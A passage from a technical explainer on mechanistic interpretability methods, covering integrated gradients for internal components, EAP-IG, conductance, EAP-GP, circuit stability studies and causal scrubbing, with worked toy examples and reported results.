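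The shares also depend on how far each component moves. Suppose toy B has clean activations a = 3 and b = 1, with baselines of 0. Either component alone still brings the metric to 1. Both slopes are 1 until the sum a + b reaches 1, a quarter of the way along the path, and 0 after that. Component a therefore gets 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and b gets 0.25, while Shapley values would give each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar disagreement for the minimum of two inputs and considered the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

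#### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", the metric is the probability of "Dublin". They moved neurons in the MLP layers from 0 to their actual activations in 20 steps. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score, then kept only those selected for most phrasings of the fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact.

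The formula Dai and colleagues give changes one neuron at a time, which would make each score equal to the neuron's zero-ablation effect. BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so nine prompts and 20 steps would require about 6.6 million gradient calculations. But they report that calculating the scores for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds. This suggests that they changed all of a layer's neurons together, which takes only 2,160 calculations, and that each score is a neuron's share of the layer's joint effect.

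Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by the size of their activation. This is weak confirmation, because the scores already favour neurons that raise that probability as their activation increases from zero. Doubling the activations is a better test because it goes beyond the range the scores cover, and it raised the probability by 31%. The neurons were also more active on web texts that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer blanked out, than on texts that mentioned only the subject. Average activation over all facts was 0.485 for the first group and 0.019 for the second.

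Researchers dispute whether such neurons store knowledge. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that editing them shifts probabilities substantially but not enough to change the model's predictions, and that the same procedure localises grammatical patterns similarly.

#### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied integrated gradients to learned features of Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders to write each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, and treated both as components. Attribution patching was accurate for most components but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten steps were much more accurate there, so they used that method instead. The path ran between the two activations when they had a pair of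 inputs, and from a baseline of zero when they had only one.

Their formula also moves one component at a time, but to save computation, Marks and colleagues move components together if none depends on another, such as all the features of one MLP output. Each gradient is then computed with the neighbouring features moved too, so the scores are shares of the joint effect and match the single-feature effects only if the features don't interact. Components in different layers need separate passes, because changing an earlier one would alter the later one's value.

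Fewer than 100 of these components accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the features, because the circuits include error terms, each of which is a whole vector. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender always predicted profession. After a person removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession, accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

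The extra passes were feasible partly because the model was small. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes attribution patching as the way to estimate these effects in practice.

### Moving the input, as in EAP-IG

A single path can serve every component if the researcher moves the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did this to score connections. Their algorithm, EAP-IG, has four steps:

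1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted inputs and store each component's outputs, z_u and z_u′.
2. Blend the two sets of embeddings in m proportions, from mostly corrupted to fully clean. For each blend, run the model forward and backward and record the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of every component v.
3. Average the m gradients for each v.
4. Score every connection from a component u to a later component v:

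score(u → v) = (z_u − z_u′) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵥ,ₖ

where gᵥ,ₖ is the gradient for v at step k. To turn the scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly add the connection with the largest absolute score that leads into a component already in the circuit. Using absolute scores keeps connections that work against the behaviour.

They chose five steps after finding that circuits were about as faithful with three steps as with many more. They suggest two explanations. Matched prompts produce similar activations, so the path is much shorter than one from a black image to a photograph, and finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral. Blended inputs also make KL divergence usable as a metric, because its gradient at those inputs is generally not zero.

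#### Why the scores need not add up

EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by a total change, which is valid for the embeddings because they move at a constant rate. A component in a later layer may change slowly at first and quickly near the end, because the layers before it are non-linear. Let y(α) be its activation as the input moves, y′(α) the rate at which it changes, and g(α) the gradient of the metric with respect to it. The component's contribution along the path is

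∫₀¹ g(α) y′(α) dα,

while the EAP-IG calculation, applied to the component, gives

[∫₀¹ g(α) dα] × [y(1) − y(0)].

The first expression minus the second is the covariance between the gradient g and the rate of change y′ along the path. The two expressions are equal if either g or y′ is constant, but they generally differ.

Toy B shows the effect on the total. Suppose both activations depend on an input x that moves from 0 to 1, with a = x and b = x². The metric reaches its maximum when x + x² = 1, at x = 0.618. Both gradients are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each averages 0.618. Each activation changes by 1, so each component scores 0.618. The scores sum to 1.236, although the metric rises by only 1. Component b gets too much credit because most of its change comes after the metric has reached its maximum.

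Sensitivity can also fail. Suppose x goes from 0 to 1 and a single component has activation x². As the activation grows, the metric rises with slope 1 until the activation reaches 0.25, then falls with slope −1. The activation reaches 0.25 when x is 0.5, so the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second. The average gradient is 0, so the component scores 0 even though it lowers the metric by 0.5.

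#### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, had already defined a score that avoids this problem. They take the integrated gradients of the inputs and use the chain rule to work out how much of that credit passes through a hidden unit y. The result is the unit's conductance:

conductance(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα.

Computing this directly was slow, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images as a result. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified it. Moving the sum over inputs inside the integral turns (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂y/∂xᵢ into y′(α), so conductance is the integral of g(α) y′(α). Its approximation in steps is

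conductance(y) ≈ Σₖ₌₁ᵐ gₖ × (yₖ − yₖ₋₁).

Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step, instead of by an equal share of the total change. It requires the same backward passes as EAP-IG. In the toy B example, conductance gives 0.618 to a and 0.382 to b, which add up to 1. With only five steps, the scores are 0.60 and 0.36, for a total of 0.96, compared with 1.20 for EAP-IG.

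Conductances across a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′) if all the information passes through that layer. The attention heads of one transformer layer do not meet this condition because the residual stream carries information around them, so the sum must include the stream. As with attribution patching, adding scores across several layers counts the same effects repeatedly, so EAP-IG totals have this error as well as the covariance error.

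In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) state that EAP-IG, which their software library recommends by default, satisfies completeness and sensitivity. The formula they print moves the input of the receiving component v directly. That input is the sum of what earlier components write, so the scores of all connections into v add up to the effect of patching v's whole input, if nothing else moves. They overlook that this guarantee does not carry over to the algorithm of Hanna and colleagues, which moves the embeddings instead.

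#### Conductance and ablation

A complete set of scores still doesn't predict the effect of each ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with ablation effects for the filters in an image classifier, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for a single gradient multiplied by the activation. They argue that the test favours the single gradient because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient at the clean point. The argument is reasonable, since conductance follows the whole network from the baseline to the input, while a single ablation leaves the other filters in their clean state.

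Conductance did better than the single gradient at finding filters characteristic of a class of images. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained small classifiers on the five highest-scoring filters and averaged the results over four sets of labels. Accuracy was 69% with filters chosen by conductance and 57% with those chosen by the single gradient. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%.

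The scores also don't reliably predict the effect of removing a group of neurons. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues ablated the 10% of neurons furthest from their baseline activations and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The average error was 458 for conductance and 457 for a single gradient in the first layer, and 256 and 255 in the second. They warn against generalising from this because they measured the output before the final softmax to avoid saturation, the problem that averaging gradients is meant to solve. The result does show that completeness for a whole layer doesn't guarantee that the scores for part of it will match the effect of ablating that part.

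### What each version costs

The number of backward passes depends on how many components can share a path. The table lists the number of passes for one pair of prompts, ten steps, and the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small. In the layer version, attention and MLP layers need separate paths because each MLP layer takes the output of the preceding attention layer as input.

| What moves | What a score estimates | Backward passes |
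|---|---|---|
| Nothing (attribution patching) | Effect of one component, from one slope | 1 |
| One component | Exact effect of ablating that component | 1,560 |
| All components of one layer | Share of the layer's joint effect | 240 |
| The input, using EAP-IG | Average slope times total change | 10 |
| The input, using conductance | Share of the total change in the output | 10 |

Each backward pass also needs a forward pass. Direct ablation needs only 156 forward passes, so the one-component version takes more computation than the ablation it replaces. The layer version becomes worthwhile when layers contain thousands of neurons or features, because the number of passes it needs doesn't depend on how many there are.

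The difference is larger for connections. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to evaluate sparse autoencoders, gives a version that moves one connection at a time. By completeness, each score would equal the effect of patching that connection. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so ten steps per connection would take about 325,000 backward passes for each pair of prompts, compared with ten for EAP-IG.

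Venhoff and colleagues instead averaged just two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run, a shortcut that Hanna and colleagues had tested. On toy A this gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is right only because the curve bends exactly halfway along the path. If the metric were min(1, 4a), the two slopes would be 0 and 4 and the shortcut would give 2, although the true effect would still be 1. Adding steps between the endpoints would correct the error.

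## When do integrated gradients give the wrong answer?

Integrated gradients multiply an average slope by the difference between a component's activation and its baseline. A component whose activation equals its baseline therefore scores zero, however much the model depends on it. In toy C, the metric is a × b. If a is 1 at both ends of the path and b rises from 0 to 1, component a scores 0 and b scores 1, although zeroing a would lower the metric from 1 to 0.

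Integrated gradients give no credit to a component whose activation equals its baseline. When the baseline comes from a corrupted input, this is usually what the researcher wants, because they are looking for what differs between the two prompts. It is harder to defend for a fixed baseline such as zero. Suppose the metric is 1 − a, where a is the component's activation, and a is zero on the clean input. The component keeps the metric high by staying inactive, but with a baseline of zero it gets no credit.

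Changing one component's baseline can also change the scores of the others. In toy B, with both baselines at 0, each component gets 0.5. If a's baseline is 0.5 instead, the metric reaches its maximum a third of the way along the path, and the scores are 0.17 for a and 0.33 for b. Component b loses a third of its score even though its activation and baseline haven't changed.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two common baselines for the inputs of small networks. Setting every feature to its average generally gave less useful scores than setting it to its minimum. They add that choosing a suitable baseline for a task in advance requires knowing a good deal about the data and the model. Averaging the scores over many baselines makes a component less likely to score zero by coincidence, but the researcher still has to choose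 the baselines.

When integrated gradients are used to find circuits in language models, the baseline is normally a corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which different corrupted prompts for the same task led to systematically different circuits. Its alternative method ranks attention heads and MLP matrices without a corrupted prompt. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each example, finds the directions that the examples share, and ranks each component by how much it contributes to those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, it matched or beat edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants. But the paper tests each ranking by giving the top components their activations from corrupted prompts, so the choice of prompt still affects the evaluation.

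### Mixtures along the path

EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The vector halfway between "John" and "Mary" probably belongs to no word, so the model did not encounter it in training, and the gradient there describes how the model responds to an unnatural input. This problem resembles the out-of-distribution objection to zero-ablation, except that the unnatural states lie between the two inputs.

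A small example shows how much the intermediate activations can matter. Suppose the activations of two components, a and b, increase together from 0 to 1, and the metric is (a + b)/2. Integrated gradients gives each component a score of 0.5. Now add the term 3a(1 − a)b to the metric. This term is zero whenever each activation is either 0 or 1, so every ablation gives the same result as before, and zeroing either component still lowers the metric by 0.5. But the added term lowers a's integrated-gradients score to 0 and raises b's to 1. The scores still sum to 1, so a completeness check can't detect the problem.

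When two prompts are closely matched, interpolating between them creates unnatural inputs only at the tokens that differ. The remaining distortion is hard to measure in a real model because there is no agreed correct attribution to compare the scores with.

### Flat stretches, and a path that bends

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) identify a different problem with the straight path. For one connection in the IOI task, they found the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They call these stretches saturation regions and argue that averaging over them makes the scores unreliable.

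Flat stretches of the path cause no error in an exact integral. Half of the path in toy A is flat, and the score is still correct because the metric doesn't change there. Flat stretches can distort EAP-IG scores, however, because EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Suppose a component's activation changes by 1, all of it in the middle three fifths of the path, where the gradient is 1. Its contribution is 1, but EAP-IG includes the two flat ends in the average and gives it 0.6. This changes the ranking only if it shrinks some components' scores more than others.

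EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model:

1. Start at the clean activations.
2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output on the corrupted input, and compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the activations.
3. Move one unit of length in the direction that reduces the distance fastest.
4. Repeat for k steps, then average the gradients of the metric at the points along the way and multiply by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

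If γ is the current point, G the model's output and x′ the corrupted activation, each step is

g = ∇‖G(γ) − G(x′)‖², γ_next = γ − g / ‖g‖.

The path therefore moves towards states where the output is changing and away from directions where it stays flat. The table shows results for GPT-2 small with circuits that kept about 2.5% of the connections. Faithfulness is 0% if the circuit performs like the full model on corrupted inputs and 100% if it performs like the full model on clean ones.

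| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

Zhang and colleagues report their largest gain, 17.7 points, on IOI. The three methods performed similarly on Greater-Than and gender bias. When compared with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, EAP-GP did better than the other two methods on Greater-Than, but on IOI it started out worse and improved only slightly at higher recall.

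EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG. Seth and colleagues say it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, as expected from one extra forward and backward pass per step. Using the extra time to run more EAP-IG steps would probably not make it match EAP-GP on IOI, since Hanna and colleagues found that circuits barely improved after the first few steps.

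The gain on this test is real, but its explanation is less certain. Changing the path changes every state at which the method takes a gradient, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of avoiding flat stretches. The formula also no longer approximates an integral between two fixed points. Because every step has length one, adding steps lengthens the path instead of dividing it more finely, and the path need not end at the corrupted activation. This may be why faithfulness sometimes fell when Zhang and colleagues used more than five steps. The scores also need not sum to the change in the metric, because the method multiplies by the straight-line difference at the end.

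### Too few steps

With too few steps, the sum can miss the part of the path where the metric changes. Suppose a metric stays at 0 until the activation reaches 0.45, rises to 1 by 0.55, and stays there. The true score is 1. Five evenly spaced steps fall at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where the slope is 0, so the estimated score is 0.

The completeness check exposes this error, because the score is 0 but the metric changes by 1. However, a score can also pass the check by luck. Ten steps put a single point on the slope and give exactly 1, while eleven put two points on it and give 1.82. With 100 steps the score is within 10% of the true value. It is safer to keep increasing the number of steps until both the total and the individual scores settle.

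If one component at a time moves along the integration path, each score should equal the effect of ablating that component. If a whole layer moves together, the scores should add up to the effect of ablating the layer. EAP-IG scores need not add up to the ablation effect even with infinitely many steps, so a mismatch doesn't indicate that more steps would help.

### Circuits that change with the data

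An integral that is accurate for one prompt may not generalize to other prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. The researcher scores each connection on every prompt in a sample, averages the scores, and applies a selection rule to the averages to get a circuit, so a different sample could have produced a different circuit.

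When every connection in GPT-2 small was patched exactly, without gradients, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Part of the instability therefore comes from how the model's behaviour varies between prompts, and the linear estimate adds to it. This comparison used plain EAP, so it doesn't show how far averaging the gradients would reduce the added noise.

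An average can be reliable even when the values vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But when many connections have averages close to the cut-off, small errors determine which of them are included in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits changed when they ran EAP-IG on altered data. They resampled the original prompts 100 times with replacement (a bootstrap), generated new datasets for the same task, and paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives the average index over pairs of circuits.

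| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
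| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

An index of 0.56 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections, and 0.33 means they share half. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index is above 0.8 under resampling. Only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets this threshold.

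Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones, which is odd because a bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. The two experiments may also have differed in other ways. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% in the experiment with new datasets. The low overlap in the bootstrap experiment is partly due to the instability of circuits that didn't work.

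Changing the settings on fixed data had even larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, switching EAP-IG from summing scores to taking their median, and from mean ablation to corrupted activations, reduced the overlap with the most typical circuit to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three, yet their error rates were almost the same, at 20% and 19%. On IOI, an overlap of 0.071 corresponds to one shared connection between circuits of 9 and 6 connections. With circuits this small, swapping a few connections changes the overlap substantially.

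The strength of the corruption also mattered. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings instead of using a corrupted prompt, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of around 0.2.

These changes are not arbitrary, though. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections, and four connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. They acknowledge that the Jaccard index counts every connection equally and could hide a core of connections that stays stable while the others change.

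In their study of word copying, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a core of connections shared by the circuits for most word-frequency groups. In every model above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits differed even between repeated runs on the same frequency group, but worked equally well. They conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. These results support a milder reading of the instability, but they were obtained with ACDC and have yet to be shown for EAP-IG.

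Seth and colleagues go further and describe the circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP as highly stable when the data are resampled. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as the same circuit. Their library scores heads, MLP layers or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared connections, and two circuits can contain the same components but connect them differently.

### What the scores cannot predict

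A positive score does not guarantee that increasing a feature would increase the output, although completeness may suggest that it does. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference can fail badly for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. A method is linear in this sense if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

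The theorem concerns someone who sees only the score and wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one feature, such as whether it rises or falls. It makes two main assumptions:

- The baseline lies outside the range of small changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

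Under these assumptions, any test based on the score satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent, each taken for the model in the class where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave differently near the input. Suppose the models have a single feature x, which is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls with slope −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 in both. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

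Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether their worst-case theorem matters for trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images, and used attribution scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Ordinary gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. For questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, which can take many runs but measures the behaviour directly.

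Bilodeau and colleagues prove their results for input features. The argument can extend to internal components if we treat a layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network, provided that the rest of the network is rich enough. But circuit research usually asks what happens when a component moves all the way to its baseline. The version of integrated gradients that moves one component measures this effect exactly, because its score equals the ablation effect. The theorem matters more when a researcher uses the score to predict the effect of a small adjustment, or of amplifying a component beyond its normal activation. The theorem does not directly cover EAP-IG, which is not complete, but the lack of completeness does not give EAP-IG any guarantee of its own.

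### Do knowledge neurons store facts?

Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a few neurons per fact in BERT and showed that suppressing or amplifying them changed the probability of the right answer. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* accepts that such neurons affect the output but disputes that they store knowledge.

The researchers used the same procedure to look for neurons that help BERT match a determiner to its noun, in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". One neuron had high scores for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". Setting these neurons to zero shifted the probabilities of other words that mark singular or plural. The method therefore localises a grammatical pattern about as well as a fact. They also found that the neurons selected for facts reflected superficial cues, such as how often words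 occur together.

This shows that finding a few high-scoring neurons is not specific evidence of knowledge. It doesn't prove that facts are stored elsewhere, since a network could keep both facts and grammar in a few neurons. The small number is weak evidence in any case, because in the grammar experiments the researchers adjusted the selection threshold until between two and five neurons remained, which guaranteed a small set. They propose instead measuring how similar the full pattern of scores is across prompts, which requires no threshold.

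They also argue that editing a fact should change what follows from it. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should answer "Canada" when asked what Rome is the capital of. If a dentist treats toothaches, the model should give the same answer about tooth pain. ROME, a related method that edits MLP weights directly, failed both kinds of test. The researchers conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which make certain words more likely in certain contexts.

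The test of reversed statements is demanding, because a model could store the link from Canada to its capital separately from the link back, and an edit to one would then leave the other intact. Someone who counts a one-way association as a stored fact could accept the result and keep the original claim. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word "knowledge" requires, which an attribution score cannot settle. Dai and colleagues' scores support a narrower claim that, relative to a baseline of zero, these neurons help raise the probability of a particular word after a particular prompt.

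## How does causal scrubbing test an explanation?

Causal scrubbing tests explanations that specify what a component computes, whereas an attribution score only estimates how much the component matters. The scores that Dai and colleagues calculated, for instance, can pick out neurons that raise the probability of "Dublin" without showing which information in the prompt those neurons respond to. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022, and Chan and colleagues, who developed it there, also wrote a longer account.

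If a component carries only one piece of information about the input, its activations on any two inputs that share that piece should be interchangeable. In a single run, causal scrubbing makes every such swap that an explanation permits.

### Writing down a hypothesis

A researcher first has to write the explanation in a form that a program can check. A formal hypothesis has three parts:

- **The network as a graph, G.** Each node is a computation, and each arrow shows which result feeds into which.
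- **A smaller graph, I, for the interpretation.** Its nodes compute features that a person can understand, such as whether the first number in a list is greater than 3.
- **A mapping from I to G.** It pairs each node of I with a different node of G. If an arrow connects two nodes of I, an arrow must also connect their counterparts in G.

Both graphs take the same inputs, which include the correct answers, and G outputs the loss. The researcher may rewrite G in any way that leaves its output unchanged on every input in the dataset. A common rewrite splits the final residual stream into the contributions of the attention heads, so a hypothesis can refer to one head's direct contribution.

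The mapping pairs a feature with an activation and provides a way to group inputs, but it doesn't specify how the activation encodes the feature. Each node of I groups the inputs by the value of its feature. If the hypothesis is right, all inputs in a group are interchangeable at the matching node of G. The hypothesis treats a node of G with no counterpart in I as irrelevant, so all inputs should be interchangeable there. Causal scrubbing tests only the claim that inputs are interchangeable in these ways, which is weaker than the full explanation.

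Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that reads three numbers. Units A, B and C feed into unit D, which determines the answer. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, D computes whether either condition holds, and C is irrelevant. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A's activations should be interchangeable because the first number is greater than 3 in both. D's activations should also be interchangeable because at least one condition holds in each input. B's should not be, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input.

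### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing runs different parts of a network on different inputs, so it unfolds the network into a tree, a step called treeification. If an activation feeds several later nodes, each of those nodes gets its own copy of the activation and of everything upstream of it. Every path from input to output then starts from its own copy of the input. If all the copies hold the same input, the tree gives the same output as the original network.

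The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its label is the right answer for this run.
2. Start at the output node and look at each node that feeds into it.
3. If a feeding node has no counterpart in I, give it the activation it has on a random input. All such nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
4. If a feeding node does have a counterpart, draw a new input at random from those that agree with the current reference on that node's feature. This becomes the reference for that branch. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the nodes that feed into it.
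5. When a branch reaches the network's input, insert that branch's current reference there.
6. Compute forwards through the tree with all the replacements in place, and record the loss.
7. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

Suppose the reference in the three-number example is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true". For D, the algorithm draws an input on which at least one condition holds, such as (1, 9, 2). That input becomes the reference for D's branch. The algorithm then draws an input for A whose first number is not greater than 3, such as (2, 4, 8), and one for B whose second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 5, 1). Under the hypothesis, A uses only the first number, so the algorithm also replaces the other two numbers in A's input, and does the same for the first and third numbers in B's. C gets a random input. The answer should still be "true",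 although no part of the network has received the original (5, 6, 7) and A's condition has changed from true to false.

Chan and colleagues prove that this procedure scrambles the inputs as much as possible, as measured by entropy, under the constraint that each node of the unfolded interpretation receives every combination of feature values as often as it does in ordinary runs.

The rule that irrelevant nodes share a random input is partly a convention. If every irrelevant node had its own random input, the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided the network into nodes, since an attention layer could be one node or eight. Chan and colleagues consider other rules reasonable and treat each as a slightly different hypothesis. Sampling more inputs separately allows more swaps, which makes the hypothesis more specific.

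Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements together, so it does not need to assume that separate effects add up. This also makes the method slow for densely connected hypotheses, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. For example, an interpretation with ten layers of two nodes, where each node reads from both nodes in the layer before, has 1,024 paths.

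### Loss recovered, and toy B

Causal scrubbing reports the loss on a scale set by two reference points:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

L_model is the original model's loss, and L_scrubbed is the average loss under causal scrubbing. L_random is usually the loss when each output is scored against the label of another, randomly chosen input. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the loss unchanged, and 0% means L_scrubbed equals L_random. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%.

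Toy B outputs min(1, a + b). Suppose both components copy one random bit x, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that a = b = x. The task is to report x, and the loss is the squared error, (output − x)². The intact network is always right, so L_model is 0. If its output is replaced with the output for a randomly chosen input, it is wrong half the time, so L_random is 0.5.

Under the hypothesis that a carries the bit and b is irrelevant, a's activation comes from an input with the same bit, while b's comes from any input. Four cases are equally likely:

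| Bit x | a | b | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.25, so the hypothesis recovers (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 50% of the loss. Under the hypothesis that both components carry the bit, both activations come from inputs with the same bit, so the output is always right and the hypothesis recovers 100%. Under the hypothesis that neither component matters, the output is unrelated to the bit and the hypothesis recovers 0%.

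Zeroing b alone still causes no loss. Scrubbing does, because it sometimes sets b to 1 when the bit is 0, which wrongly switches the output on. The network works when b is removed, but its output can still change with b's value. The hypothesis that b is irrelevant implies that b's value doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing tests it by resampling b instead of zeroing it.

### Case study: balanced parentheses

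Chan and colleagues first applied the method to a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer, trained to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model classified 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. Scoring its outputs against shuffled labels raised the loss to 4.30.

A string of parentheses is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting test requires that the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones as you read from the right. The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the nesting test at the first step.

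The researchers already had an informal explanation from earlier work on the model. L0H0, a head in the first layer, calculates the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string. MLP layers turn these proportions into test results. L1H0 and L2H0 pass on the result of the count test, and L2H1 passes on the result of the nesting test. They turned this explanation into a series of hypotheses, and in each one they treated everything left out as irrelevant.

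| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1H0 and L2H0 carry the count test, L2H1 the nesting test | 88% | 88% |
| L1H0 and L2H0 also carry whether the string starts with "(" | 93% | 91% |
| Adds that L1H0 and L2H0 get this from L0H0 and the first token | 88% | 87% |
| Adds that L0H0 writes the proportion along one direction | 88% | 87% |
| Instead adds that L2H1 reads a separate nesting result at each position | 77% | 85% |
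| Same, with a corrected definition of the proportion | 84% | 88% |
| Combines the detailed accounts of all three heads | 72% | 82% |

The first hypothesis failed mostly on balanced strings, where the loss was 1.31, compared with 0.25 on unbalanced ones. On a balanced string, the algorithm could replace the activations of L1H0 and L2H0 with those from a string such as ")(()", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. This raised the loss because the two heads also respond to whether a string starts with a closing parenthesis. No balanced string does.

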